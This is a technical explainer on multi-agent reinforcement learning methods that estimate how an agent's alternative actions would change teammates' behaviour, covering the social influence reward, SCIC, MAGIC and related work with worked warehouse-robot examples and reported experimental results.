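# Simulating one's own alternative actions to estimate how they change teammates' behaviour in multi-agent learning

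## Background: what it means to ask how a teammate would have responded

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several artificial agents learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. Each agent's results depend partly on what the others do, which it can influence through its own actions. One family of methods tries to measure this influence. The learning agent takes a situation it has been in, replaces its action with another it could have taken, and simulates how its teammates would have responded. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) ask, "How would j's action change if I had acted differently in this situation?" The answer can serve as a training reward, help assign credit for a result, or guide the agent's next move.

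Suppose two robots, A and B, work in a warehouse. A stands by a crate that moves only when two robots push it. B is stacking shelves around the corner and cannot see the crate. A can signal or stay silent, and B can then come and help or carry on stacking. The team gains 1 point for moving the crate and loses 0.1 points for sending a signal. B comes with probability 0.8 after a signal and 0.3 after silence. A is the source agent, the agent whose action we vary to see its effect on others. If A stayed silent, signalling is its counterfactual action, which it could have taken in that situation but did not.

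### The Markov game and the training set-up

Researchers usually describe such a scene as a Markov game, or stochastic game, which *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) credits to Littman (1994). The game has a set of states and a set of possible actions for each agent. A transition rule $P(s'|s,\mathbf{a})$ gives the probability of the next state $s'$ when the agents together take actions $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$. Each agent $j$ also has a reward function $r^j$. An agent's policy is the rule by which it picks actions from what it observes. The policy is usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each action. Two numbers, 0.8 and 0.3, completely describe B's policy in the warehouse.

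An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. Its expected value is

$$J^j(\Pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\Pi}\big[\, r^j_0 + \gamma\, r^j_1 + \gamma^2 r^j_2 + \dots \big],$$

where $r^j_t$ is the reward that agent $j$ receives at step $t$, $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and $\Pi$ stands for the policies of all the agents together. The $\Pi$ is where the difficulty comes from. With a single agent the game reduces to a Markov decision process, the standard model of ordinary reinforcement learning. With more than one, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) stresses, every agent has its own value function and all of these functions depend on all of the policies. Signalling is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 to the team and silence 0.3, but only because B responds as it does. If B ignored signals, sending one would simply waste 0.1.

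Two more terms come from single-agent learning. A critic is a learned predictor of future reward from a state, or from a state and actions. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out, or a critic predicts it to be, than the average in that situation. In *The Trace Is the State*, a paper on teams of language-model agents, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) write it as the expected final reward given the situation and the action, minus the expected final reward given the situation alone. If A signals half the time, its average is 0.5, so signalling has an advantage of +0.2 and silence has an advantage of −0.2. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely.

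Most of these methods deal with cooperative teams under partial observation, where all agents share one reward and each sees only part of the state. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) sets out the usual formal version, in which an agent's policy maps the whole history of its own observations and actions to its next action, because the current observation may leave out something the agent needs. A teammate's response therefore depends on its memory as well as its current observation.

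The dominant training arrangement is centralised training for decentralised execution, which gives Amato's text its title. During training, the algorithm may use information that no single agent will have later, such as the true state or the other agents' policies. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own history. Amato observes that nobody seems to have defined the arrangement formally, and he counts as centralised anything used in learning that is unavailable during execution. A critic may use this central information because, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, critics play no part in execution. For the same reason, A's learning algorithm can simulate B by querying B's actual network during training, even if A will never have access to that network on the warehouse floor.

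### Three effects of one action

A's signal can change B's next action, B's later situation, or the policy that B learns. These effects can differ in size and even in direction, and researchers use different methods to estimate them.

The first effect is on B's next action. B's policy stays the same and only its input changes, so the probability that B comes rises from 0.3 to 0.8. Jaques and colleagues estimate this effect and give agents an extra reward for it, called the social influence reward. In one of their game environments, an agent trained this way moved only when it was pursuing an apple and otherwise stood still. Its movement therefore revealed to a second agent that there was an apple outside the second agent's field of view, which shifted that agent's action probabilities.

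The effect on a teammate's later situation is also defined with the teammate's policy held fixed, but it unfolds over several steps. B leaves its shelves, arrives at the crate, and may be in the wrong place when a delivery comes in. An action can have a large effect of this kind while hardly changing the teammate's next move. In *MAGIC*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a hunter that steps aside for its partner, which has little immediate effect but later lets the partner reach a better position for the capture. Their method compares teammates' predicted states several steps ahead. Chen and colleagues also look at later consequences, but they let the rest of the team finish its run and then record the final reward.

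Final reward is an ambiguous measure of influence on teammates, because an action can affect the outcome through their responses or by changing the environment directly. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI system that suggests a treatment and a clinician who may override it. A different suggestion might appear to help the patient only because the clinician responds differently, not because the suggested treatment is better. A follow-up, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), separates the two effects for one simulated sepsis patient whose treatment failed. It estimates that the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10. It attributes 45.6% of that effect to how the clinician and the AI would have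 acted afterwards, and 54.4% to the change in the patient's condition.

The third effect is on learning. Suppose A signals when there is no crate to move. B still comes 80% of the time, so the effect on its next action is as large as ever, and the effect on its later situation is a wasted trip. After many wasted trips B's training will push the 0.8 down. Jaques and colleagues make a similar point about communication, that a speaker who sends unreliable messages would lose its influence over a listener it meets repeatedly. (Memory can produce something that looks the same from outside. A policy that reads its own history may discount a signal after two false alarms in one shift without any learning having taken place.)

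*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method based on this third effect. An ordinary learner treats the other agent as a static part of the environment. If $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ are the parameters of the two agents' policies, it improves its value $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$ against the other agent's current policy. A LOLA learner instead improves $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2)$, its value after the other agent has taken one anticipated learning step $\Delta\theta^2$, and accounts for how its own policy affects that step. This is usually called opponent shaping, which *LOQA* (2024) describes as steering the other agent throughout its learning process. Despite the name, the idea applies equally to teammates.

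### Observing, intervening and asking a counterfactual question

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) arranges causal questions in three layers called seeing, doing and imagining. For a driver, "will I avoid an accident if I brake hard?" is a question about doing, and "was it the hard braking that prevented the accident?" is a question about imagining. One addition to the warehouse makes the answers at all three layers differ.

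Observing means recording which things occur together. Suppose a bell rings half the time and both robots detect it. A signals nine times in ten when the bell rings and one time in ten when it does not. When the bell rings, B comes with probability 1.0 after a signal and 0.5 after silence; without the bell, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1. Averaged over the bell, these are still 0.8 and 0.3. But a log of only signals and visits would show that B came after 96% of signals and 14% of silences. That gap is 82 percentage points, while the signal itself accounts for 50, because the bell makes A more likely to signal and B more likely to come. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) gives an everyday example, in which visits to the doctor correlate with illness but staying away makes nobody healthier.

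Intervening means forcing a variable to take a value and asking what follows in general. B comes 80% of the time when A is forced to signal regardless of the bell, and 30% of the time when A is forced to stay silent. The usual notation is $P(y\,|\,do(x))$, while $P(y\,|\,x)$ is used for observation. The *do* removes the bell's influence on A's choice and leaves everything else unchanged. Comparing signals with silences separately for occasions with and without the bell would give the same 50-point difference, but this requires a record of the bell.

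A counterfactual question is about one particular occasion, such as one when the bell did not ring, A stayed silent, and B did not come. Would B have come if A had signalled? *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard procedure in three steps: infer the unobserved background conditions from what happened, change the action, and predict the result under those same conditions. Suppose B draws a random number between 0 and 1 and comes if it is below B's current probability of coming, which is 0.1 after silence and 0.6 after a signal. B stayed away after silence, so its number was above 0.1. A signal would have brought B if that number was below 0.6, which has a probability of 0.5/0.9, or about 56%. If B had drawn a new number after the signal, the probability would have been 60%.

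The gap between 56% and 60% is small, but the two figures are answers to different questions, and the literature uses its terms loosely here. Schulte and Poupart separate "what-if" questions, which fix the situation and change the action, from "hindsight" questions, which also use the observed outcome. "What if I had taken a shot instead of passing?" is a what-if question. It becomes a hindsight question once the player adds that the team failed to score. Jaques and colleagues call their estimate counterfactual because it holds one specific situation fixed, which makes it a what-if estimate in Schulte and Poupart's terms. The comparisons in *MAGIC* and the re-runs by Chen and colleagues also address what-if questions. The sepsis analysis uses hindsight, so it needs stronger assumptions about the background conditions.

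### Learning with and without a simulator

Model-free learning works from experienced rewards, without a learned simulator of the world or of other agents. A model-free robot A would sometimes signal and sometimes stay silent, and its policy would shift towards signalling because signals earned more reward on average. A would have no model of B. This would still be true if A had a critic, which may predict a reward of 0.7 for signalling and 0.3 for silence without predicting that B will come. Some critic-based methods compare an agent's action with its alternatives, but they hold the teammates' actions fixed, so they leave out how the teammates would have responded.

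Model-based learning adds a forward model, a learned predictor of the next state from the current state and everyone's actions. Since those include the teammates' actions, simulating more than one step also requires the teammates' policies or a model of other agents, which is a learned predictor of what they will do. Kaddour and colleagues say the appeal of model-based learning is the promise of sample efficiency, since the learner can draw simulated experience from the model instead of the real environment. Whether the simulation can be used to answer a *do* question depends on where the model's training data came from. According to *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021), when the learning agent controlled its own data collection, the transition model it estimates is exactly the interventional quantity. A forward model fitted to somebody else's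 warehouse logs that don't record the bell could learn the 82-point gap instead.

### The common recipe

Nearly all the methods fix a situation, replace the source agent's action, obtain the teammate's response, compare it with the response to the original action, and then use the difference in some way.

Fixing the situation takes care because a teammate's response can depend on its memory. Jaques and colleagues hold constant the teammate's view of the environment and the internal state of its recurrent network, which carries its memory of earlier steps. Yu and colleagues hold constant the full state and the other agents' current actions. Chen and colleagues hold constant the trace, the complete written record of the team's run, up to the message in question.

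In a Markov game the agents act simultaneously, so if A's action is replaced, B cannot react until the next step. The basic version of the influence reward avoids this problem by having the source agent move first. In *MAGIC* the teammates keep their actual actions for the first step and respond from the second step on. Such a continuation, simulated or real, is called a rollout, and rollouts that start from the same point and differ only in the source agent's first action are called branches. Branches can be compared by action probabilities, future states or final rewards, and these comparisons correspond to quite different claims about influence. The difference between branches can then be used in training, as an intrinsic reward (one that the designer adds to the task's own) or as an advantage, or during play, to help the agent choose among actions.

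The teammate's response can come from its actual policy, a learned model of that policy, or a real re-run. Centralised training gives access to the actual policy, so B's network can be run once with the signal and once with silence, and the action probabilities read off each time. Jaques and colleagues instead train a model on the actions that an agent sees others take. No agent then needs access to another's network, but errors in the model carry over into the estimated response. Chen and colleagues use re-runs. They return a team of language-model agents to a recorded point, replace one message, and let the agents downstream carry on, so that the response is "executed, not predicted". This is exact, apart from sampling noise, if the trace contains everything that affects what follows. In a physical environment, a re-run would be difficult or impossible, because someone would have to put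 the crate back, return B to its half-filled shelf and restore the battery levels each time A wanted to know what a signal would have done.

A method can also apply a teammate's real policy to predicted states. *MAGIC* runs the teammates' current policies inside a learned forward model, so from the second step onwards even a perfect copy of B responds to states that the model predicted and that may never have occurred. If A moves first and the method uses only B's immediate reply, B's policy receives a state that really occurred, and only the signal is hypothetical.

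## Predicting a teammate's next action under alternative actions

The shortest useful simulation stops at a teammate's next action. The social influence reward of Jaques and colleagues works this way. At each step $t$ the source agent $k$ receives

$$r_t^k = \alpha e_t^k + \beta c_t^k,$$

with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that the designer chooses. The first term contains the task's own reward, $e_t^k$, and the second contains the influence reward, $c_t^k$. The simulation goes into computing $c_t^k$.

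### From alternative actions to a reward

Take the warehouse again, but with a more responsive B, which comes with probability 0.9 after a signal and 0.2 after silence. A signals half the time and has just signalled. The algorithm holds B's view and memory fixed and runs B's network once for each action A could have taken, which gives 0.9 and 0.2. It then averages the two, weighting each by the probability that A would have taken the action in question: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. This average is B's marginal policy. It is the best prediction of B's behaviour for somebody who knows how A tends to act but not what A did this time. (Jaques and colleagues describe it as the teammate's policy if it did not consider the source agent, which is a little loose, because a B that really ignored signals might never come at all.)

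The last step measures how far B's actual response lies from the marginal. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between two probability distributions $p$ and $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p\,\|\,q] = \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they separate. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For the signal, B's actual distribution is 0.9 for coming and 0.1 for staying, against a marginal of 0.55 and 0.45, so A earns

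$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.55} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.45} \approx 0.293 \text{ nats}.$$

Had A stayed silent, it would have earned

$$0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.55} + 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.45} \approx 0.258 \text{ nats}.$$

With several teammates the algorithm adds up the divergences:

$$c_t^k = \sum_{j\neq k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big[\,p(a_t^j \mid a_t^k, z_t)\;\Big\|\;\sum_{\tilde a^k} p(a_t^j \mid \tilde a^k, z_t)\,p(\tilde a^k \mid z_t)\Big].$$

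Here $\tilde a^k$ ranges over the actions the source agent could have taken, and $z_t$ is everything the algorithm holds fixed, including the teammate's view and memory.

In this example, staying silent earns the agent almost as much reward as signalling, because it shifts B's behaviour nearly as far from the marginal in the opposite direction. The reward measures how large a shift is, but not whether it helps anyone.

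The influence reward also depends on how often A takes each action. If A signals 90% of the time and B responds as before, the marginal rises to 0.83. A signal then earns only 0.020 nats, because B would expect one anyway, while a rare silence earns 0.954. If A always signals, it earns nothing, however strongly B would react to silence. A high influence reward therefore requires a teammate that responds and a source agent that varies its actions.

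Jaques and colleagues found the method robust to the choice of measure. Besides KL divergence, they tried the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL, and pointwise mutual information, which scores only the action that the teammate actually takes.

### Why the average reward is mutual information

The mutual information between two variables is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For the actions of agents $k$ and $j$ in a fixed situation $z$, it is

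$$I(A^k;A^j\mid z)=\sum_{a^k,\,a^j}p(a^k,a^j\mid z)\,\Big[\ln p(a^k,a^j\mid z)-\ln p(a^k\mid z)-\ln p(a^j\mid z)\Big].$$

The joint probability $p(a^k,a^j\mid z)$ equals $p(a^k\mid z)\,p(a^j\mid a^k,z)$. Substituting this makes $\ln p(a^k\mid z)$ cancel inside the brackets, and what remains is

$$I(A^k;A^j\mid z)=\sum_{a^k}p(a^k\mid z)\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(a^j\mid a^k,z)\,\big\|\,p(a^j\mid z)\big].$$

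The divergence on the right is the influence reward for one teammate. The sum weights this divergence by how often the source agent takes each action, so the expected influence reward is the mutual information.

In the example, the mean of 0.293 and 0.258 is 0.275 nats. This equals the reduction in uncertainty (entropy) about whether B will come, which falls from 0.688 nats without knowledge of A's action to an average of 0.413 with it. If A signals 90% of the time, the mutual information falls to 0.113 nats.

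Jaques and colleagues rewarded the agent with the value for the specific action taken rather than this average, because that value shows which of the agent's actions had the effect. They expected this to make the reward easier to learn from. They caution that, although the equivalence holds for the reward's expected value, whether a policy trained on it ends up with high mutual information depends on how learning goes.

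The equivalence also connects the influence reward to empowerment, an older intrinsic reward based on the mutual information between an agent's actions and the future state of its environment. Influence is a social version of empowerment that replaces the future state with another agent's action. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026), agents instead seek control over their own future states and treat everyone else's actions as interference. A designer can also make an agent "altruistic" by having it maximise a specific teammate's empowerment. The influence reward does not offer this option because it rewards changing others' actions regardless of who benefits.

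### Replacing the teammate's network with a model

The basic method needs access to the teammate's actual network and a source agent that moves first. To keep the agents from all waiting for one another, Jaques and colleagues divided them into a group that earned the influence reward and a group that the first could influence.

A learned model of other agents removes both requirements. Each agent gets a second set of network layers, including its own recurrent memory, on top of the layers that process its camera image. These extra layers take in the agent's own view and everyone's latest actions, and they output a probability for each action that each other agent might take next. Training is ordinary supervised learning, and the loss is the cross-entropy,

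$$L = -\sum_{j\neq k}\ln \hat p\big(a^j_{t+1}\mid \mathbf{a}_t, s^k_t\big),$$

where $s^k_t$ is what agent $k$ sees and $\mathbf{a}_t$ holds everyone's current actions. The loss is small when the model gave high probability to the actions that followed. To compute its influence, the agent swaps its own entry in $\mathbf{a}_t$ for each alternative, reads off the predictions, and applies the same formula as before. Influence now runs from one time step to the next, so every agent can influence every other.

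Predicting B's response to A's action is hard because the environment changes before B responds. If A pushes a pallet into the aisle, B chooses its next action after finding the aisle blocked, and B's memory has changed as well. A model that predicts B's next action directly from A's current view has to account for these changes without explicitly representing the next state or having access to B's observations.

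Because errors in the model make the influence reward noisy, Jaques and colleagues give this reward only when the teammate is within the source agent's field of view, where the predictions are more accurate. They accept that this may encourage agents to stay close together, and defend it by saying that people like company too. However, if A can't see B around the corner, A gets no influence reward for a signal that brings B to the crate, even though signalling is most useful when A can't see B.

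Jaques and colleagues do not report how often the model predicted the right action, so the only evidence of its accuracy is indirect. In their random search over training settings, the best weight on the prediction loss was 15.0 in one game and 10.9 in the other for agents that used the model to compute a reward. For agents that trained the same model without using it for a reward, the best weights were 1.3 and 1.7. A random search can produce such differences by chance, but they fit the idea that the reward needs good predictions.

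### The experiments in Cleanup and Harvest

Jaques and colleagues tested three versions of the reward in two grid games with five agents each. Each agent earns 1 point for every apple it collects and keeps its own score, so the agents are teammates only in that they all do better if they cooperate. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agent cleans a river, and an agent cannot pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples regrow faster near unpicked apples, so greedy picking destroys the supply. Agents can also fire a beam that takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target.

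All agents learned with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a standard model-free method. For each condition, the researchers searched randomly over training settings and ran the best one with five random seeds. They gradually increased the weight on the influence reward during training. They compared each version with a plain A3C baseline and with an ablation that used the same network but no influence reward.

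The basic version used the teammates' actual networks. In its ablation, agents could see one another's actions, even those of agents outside their view, but received no influence reward. Seeing the actions helped somewhat, but adding the reward eventually led to significantly higher collective reward in both games, and in Harvest only the agents with the reward learned much. The best settings had one source agent in Cleanup and three in Harvest. The best Cleanup setting also gave the influence reward to the agents being influenced, so that result does not isolate the effect of rewarding the source agent alone.

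In the communication version, each agent also sends one symbol at every step, which the others receive at the next step. The best settings had nine possible symbols in Cleanup and seven in Harvest. A separate part of the network picks the symbol, and the influence reward trains only this part. Movement is still trained only on the reward from apples, so a listener has no reason to react to a symbol unless reacting gets it more apples. In Cleanup, training worked best when the symbol-picking part received no task reward. In the ablation, agents whose symbol-picking part was trained only on task reward learned more slowly and scored significantly less for most of training.

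In the version where agents model other agents, the ablation trained the model but did not use its predictions to compute a reward. This alone improved on A3C, perhaps because predicting others' actions forces the network to extract useful features from its camera image. Agents that also received the influence reward did consistently even better.

These are the final collective rewards. The last row shows results for an earlier method by Hughes and colleagues. Its agents lose reward when their scores differ too much from the group's, so they need to see everyone's rewards.

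| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| A3C baseline | 89 | 485 |
| Influence, teammates' actual networks | 190 | 1073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, model of other agents | 392 | 588 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |

All three versions beat A3C in both games. The version with a model beats inequity aversion only in Cleanup, while the other two beat it only in Harvest. The version with a model scores 588 in Harvest, compared with 1073 for the version that uses real networks, but its score in Cleanup is twice as high. These two versions also differ in who earns the reward, when influence counts, and whether the teammate has to be visible, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of model error.

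Collective reward can be misleading in Harvest. If one agent never learns to pick apples, the other four have less competition, the trees last longer, and collective reward rises. Jaques and colleagues discarded any seed in which this happened, following earlier work. They also recomputed the results with collective reward multiplied by an index of how equally the agents shared it, and the influence agents still scored higher.

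The clearest case of the reward producing cooperation is the Cleanup agent that moved only when it was after an apple. At one point in the game, a teammate had been cleaning the river and could not see whether apples had appeared. The source agent turned away from the apple patch and stayed put, which signalled to the teammate that there were none. This worked because the teammates' networks received the source agent's action as an input even when it was out of sight. This is a case study of one successful agent, chosen after the fact, and it does not establish how common such signalling was.

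Results from the small test game Box Trapped are easier to interpret. One agent is locked in a box, and another can either open it or keep eating from an endless supply of apples. Plain A3C agents opened the box in 0% of runs. Agents with the influence reward opened it in 88%, usually within the first few steps, and the influence reward spiked when they did. Freeing the trapped agent is about as influential as an action can be, since an agent in a box has few options. The results confirm that the reward encourages the behaviour its designers intended, in a game where influencing the other agent also happens to help it.

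In the communication version, an agent's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10% of time steps. Listeners reacted to only a few messages, and the listeners who were influenced most also tended to earn more. The researchers measured the mutual information between one agent's message symbol and another's next action. They found clear coordination only in steps with at least average influence, and the effect nearly vanished when averaged over a whole game. Agents without the influence reward showed almost no coordination through messages.

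### Attempts to reproduce the gains

Other groups have since tested the reward with much less encouraging results, although none of the tests described here repeats the original training procedure exactly.

In the closest study, *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the version of the influence method that uses a model of other agents, gave the influence reward to all five agents, and tuned each method in the comparison separately. In Cleanup, the influence agents did only marginally better than independent agents with no intrinsic reward. They did about as well as agents with a curiosity reward, which rewards an agent for reaching situations its own model predicts badly and does not treat other agents specially. Methods in which agents see one another's rewards or share a network did better. In Harvest, most of the methods, including influence,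 scored about the same.

Xiang and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), another model-free method, instead of A3C, and trained for at most one million steps because they wanted to know which methods learn from little experience. Jaques and colleagues spent between 20 and 350 million steps just on raising the weight of the influence reward. The newer result therefore shows that the influence reward helps little early in training, but does not show whether it would have helped later. The tie with curiosity is still a problem for the original account, because it suggests that some of the early benefit may come from having any extra incentive to explore.

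In the master's thesis *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Heemskerk (2020) also used PPO to test curiosity and empowerment rewards in the same two games. He found no conclusive evidence that intrinsic rewards changed the results significantly, and PPO failed altogether in Harvest. He acknowledges that he did not tune the training settings, which weakens the result considerably, since Jaques and colleagues tuned their method heavily. The public code *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, timf34's copy of the open-source version begun by Eugene Vinitsky and Natasha Jaques, includes a model of other agents. However, its documentation also has plots only for untuned PPO, and according to the documentation, A3C "remains untested".

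*Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) reports the most informative failure. The team, which included Angeliki Lazaridou, one of the original authors, tested influence through messages in a simple task. A speaker sees a handwritten digit and sends one of 20 symbols. A listener sees the symbol and a second digit, and both agents score 1 if the listener names the sum. Without communication, the best possible average is 0.1, and the researchers counted a run as good if it ended above 0.2. None of the 50 runs with the influence reward were good, the same result as with no added incentive.

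Eccles and colleagues offer an explanation that follows from the formula. The reward depends on whether different symbols would produce different actions from the listener in the same situation. It does not require the symbol to depend on what the speaker sees. If the listener acts differently for every symbol, the speaker can earn a high influence reward by choosing symbols at random, which conveys nothing. At the start of training, the listener may also ignore all symbols, in which case every symbol earns zero and the speaker has nothing to learn from. In Eccles and colleagues' runs, the speaker seemed unable to gain any influence.

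Two other incentives did work. Rewarding the speaker for sending different symbols in different situations succeeded in 49 of 50 runs. Rewarding the listener for acting differently from how it would have acted without the messages succeeded in 44 of 50. This second reward is close to the original influence measure, but it trains the listener instead of the speaker. With both incentives, all 50 runs succeeded.

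The influence reward also brought no significant improvement in Treasure Hunt, a 500-step game in which one agent can find a treasure and only the other can reach it, so its failure in the digit task may not be due to that task's simplicity as a single-step game. In Treasure Hunt, communication emerged in 14 of 50 runs with no added incentive and in 47 with both new incentives. In Cleanup and Harvest, by contrast, agents with the influence reward learned to send symbols that matched their own actions. It is unclear from this comparison which feature of the games or the training made the difference.

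### Later one-step measures

Later researchers kept the one-step comparison and changed what it compares. Du, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the teammate's next action with its next state. Their method, SCIC, measures

$$I\big(S^j_{t+1};\,A^k_t \mid S^k_t = s^k_t\big),$$

the mutual information between the source agent's current action and the teammate's next state, given the source agent's own state.

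The reward depends on the situation and is the same whichever action the agent takes. In the example with equally likely signals, the original method gives a reward of 0.293 for the signal and 0.258 for silence, whereas a situation-based version of it would give 0.275 for either. An agent trained with a situation-based reward learns to get into positions from which it could affect others. Du and colleagues give the example of two robots that are close together and on course to meet, where whatever one does next matters to the other.

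Switching from actions to states changes which effect the method estimates. A can change where B will be one step later by parking across B's aisle, but not by sending a signal, because B cannot react to the signal until the next step. Unless a teammate's state includes a record of the signals it has received, SCIC detects physical effects like blocking and pushing but misses communication, which the influence reward detected in Cleanup. SCIC also measures effects on the teammate's state only one step ahead, and Yu and colleagues built their multi-step method partly to catch the delayed effects it misses.

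SCIC cannot read the teammate's next state off a policy network, so it needs a forward model. It trains one on stored experience, feeds it actions drawn uniformly at random, and compares the predicted next state for a particular action with a mixture of predictions over 64 samples. No agent ever carries out these random actions. A further network then estimates the mutual information by learning to distinguish matching pairs of actions and next states from mismatched ones. If $T$ is that network's output, the estimate is

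$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[T] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}\big[e^{T}\big],$$

which in theory never exceeds the true value and approaches it as $T$ improves.

SCIC uses random actions because the stored experience comes from many old versions of the agents' policies. Du and colleagues prove that any policy that gives every action some probability will reveal whether an effect exists. The size of the mutual information still depends on the policy, which is why it fell from 0.275 to 0.113 when A signalled more often. Choosing actions uniformly therefore also puts all situations on the same scale. In a pursuit game with five predators, a version of SCIC that took its actions from stored experience did clearly worse than the full method.

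Du and colleagues also ran the original influence reward as a baseline, with all agents receiving it. SCIC scored higher in pursuit, in a navigation task and in a task where agents spread out along a line, each with several team sizes. Its lead was small with four predators, and with three agents on the line it only matched a competing mutual-information method. They tried weights from 0 to 0.5 on the influence term, and 0.01 worked best.

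*PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) combines influence with curiosity by rewarding agents for influencing one another towards new situations. This gives influence a purpose that the original reward lacks, although new situations are not necessarily useful.

In very large groups, computing every agent's influence on every other agent becomes impractical. Mean-field methods let each agent respond to the average action of its neighbours, as if they were a single agent. This average gives a neighbour in a fight the same weight as an idle one. *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2025) uses a counterfactual comparison to weight the neighbours.

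Their method turns the question around. Instead of asking how its action would change a neighbour's behaviour, the agent asks how its own policy would change if the average action $\bar a$ were replaced by the action $a^k$ of one particular neighbour:

$$TE^k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,\pi(\cdot\mid s,\bar a)\;\big\|\;\pi(\cdot\mid s, do(\bar a = a^k))\big].$$

The agent acts on a new average that gives more weight to neighbours with a larger $TE^k$. A small constant added to every $TE^k$ keeps the weights from becoming too uneven. The agent runs only its own network, so it doesn't need access to its neighbours' policies or a model of them, and so avoids the prediction errors such a model would introduce. The comparison only changes what the agent pays attention to, so there is no influence reward. One limitation is that a neighbour that happens to act like the average neighbour gets a score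 near zero, however important it is.

Ma and colleagues trained their agents in battles of 64 against 64, then tested them in larger battles without retraining. At 100 against 100, the agents won nearly 100% of battles against a plain mean-field method trained at that size. At 400 against 400, with more than six times as many agents as in training, they won only 32% against opponents trained at that size. Attention-based weights, which reflect how similar two agents' features are, performed less well in the larger battles. Random weights did worse than a plain average, so not just any uneven weighting would have helped.

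## Rolling alternatives forward over several steps, and how errors grow

Robot A stands in a narrow aisle, three cells ahead of robot B, which is carrying a box towards A. A can back into a side bay or stay where it is. A's choice doesn't affect B for the next two steps, because B moves forward one cell at a time as long as the cell in front is free. On the third step, B has to stop if A is still in the aisle. The influence reward of Jaques and colleagues compares B's next actions, and SCIC compares B's next states, so neither rewards A for backing into the bay.

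Yu and colleagues prove the general version. Suppose that replacing the source agent's action changes no teammate's state at the next step, but changes at least one teammate's state $d$ steps later. A one-step score is zero, while a score that covers at least $d$ steps is positive.

To measure a delayed effect, the algorithm has to simulate a teammate's later situation with everyone's policy held fixed. This requires a forward model, and each prediction after the first starts from an earlier prediction, including any errors in it. A longer rollout therefore captures more delayed effects but predicts them less reliably.

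### How MAGIC compares branches

The forward model in MAGIC is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units. Yu and colleagues train it on real transitions, minimising the squared error of its one-step predictions.

For each step in the training data, MAGIC treats each agent in turn as the source. The factual branch keeps the action the agent took, and each counterfactual branch replaces it with one of $K = 64$ alternatives, drawn uniformly from the actions available at that moment. In the first simulated step, all branches start from the same real state and use the teammates' real actions. From the second step on, the algorithm computes what each agent would observe in the predicted state, runs each agent's current policy on those observations, and feeds the resulting actions back into the forward model. In StarCraft, computing the observations means recalculating which units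 each agent could see and which enemies would be in range. The rollout ends after $H = 3$ steps.

MAGIC then compares where the teammates end up. Let $z_j(\hat s)$ be the features of teammate $j$ in a predicted state $\hat s$, such as its position and velocity, or its health in StarCraft. The algorithm rescales each feature by its usual spread so that positions and health points count comparably. The score of source agent $i$ in a team of $N$ is

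$$\tilde c_i(t)=\frac{1}{K(N-1)}\sum_{j\neq i}\sum_{b=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}w_h\,\big\lVert z_j(\hat s^{\,f}_{t+h})-z_j(\hat s^{\,b}_{t+h})\big\rVert_2 ,$$

where $\hat s^{\,f}$ is a state in the factual branch and $\hat s^{\,b}$ the corresponding state in counterfactual branch $b$. The formula takes the distance between a teammate's two predicted futures and averages it over branches, teammates and steps. The weights $w_h$ add up to 1, and in the main experiments all steps count equally.

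The aisle example has one teammate and one alternative action. If we ignore the rescaling, B reaches cells 1, 2 and 3 if A backs out, and cells 1, 2 and 2 if A stays. The distances are 0, 0 and 1, so the three-step score is 1/3. With a five-step horizon, the distances would be 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the score would be 1.2.

This calculation assumes that A keeps staying after the first step. In MAGIC, the source agent also follows its current policy from the second step on. If that policy makes A back out one step later, B never has to stop and the score is zero. The score therefore measures the effect of a single action when the agent behaves as usual afterward, so a delay that the agent would promptly correct receives a low score.

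Distance is symmetrical, so A earns the same 1/3 for staying in B's way as for getting out of it. MAGIC handles this with a gate that shrinks the reward when the team's last step looks bad for the task. MAGIC also rescales and caps the score, and adds the gated result to the task reward with a weight of 0.05.

Like SCIC, a one-step version of MAGIC can detect only physical effects, such as a push. Even with more steps, some of the difference between branches may not result from changes in the teammate's decisions, since a robot that A has pushed aside stays displaced whatever it decides.

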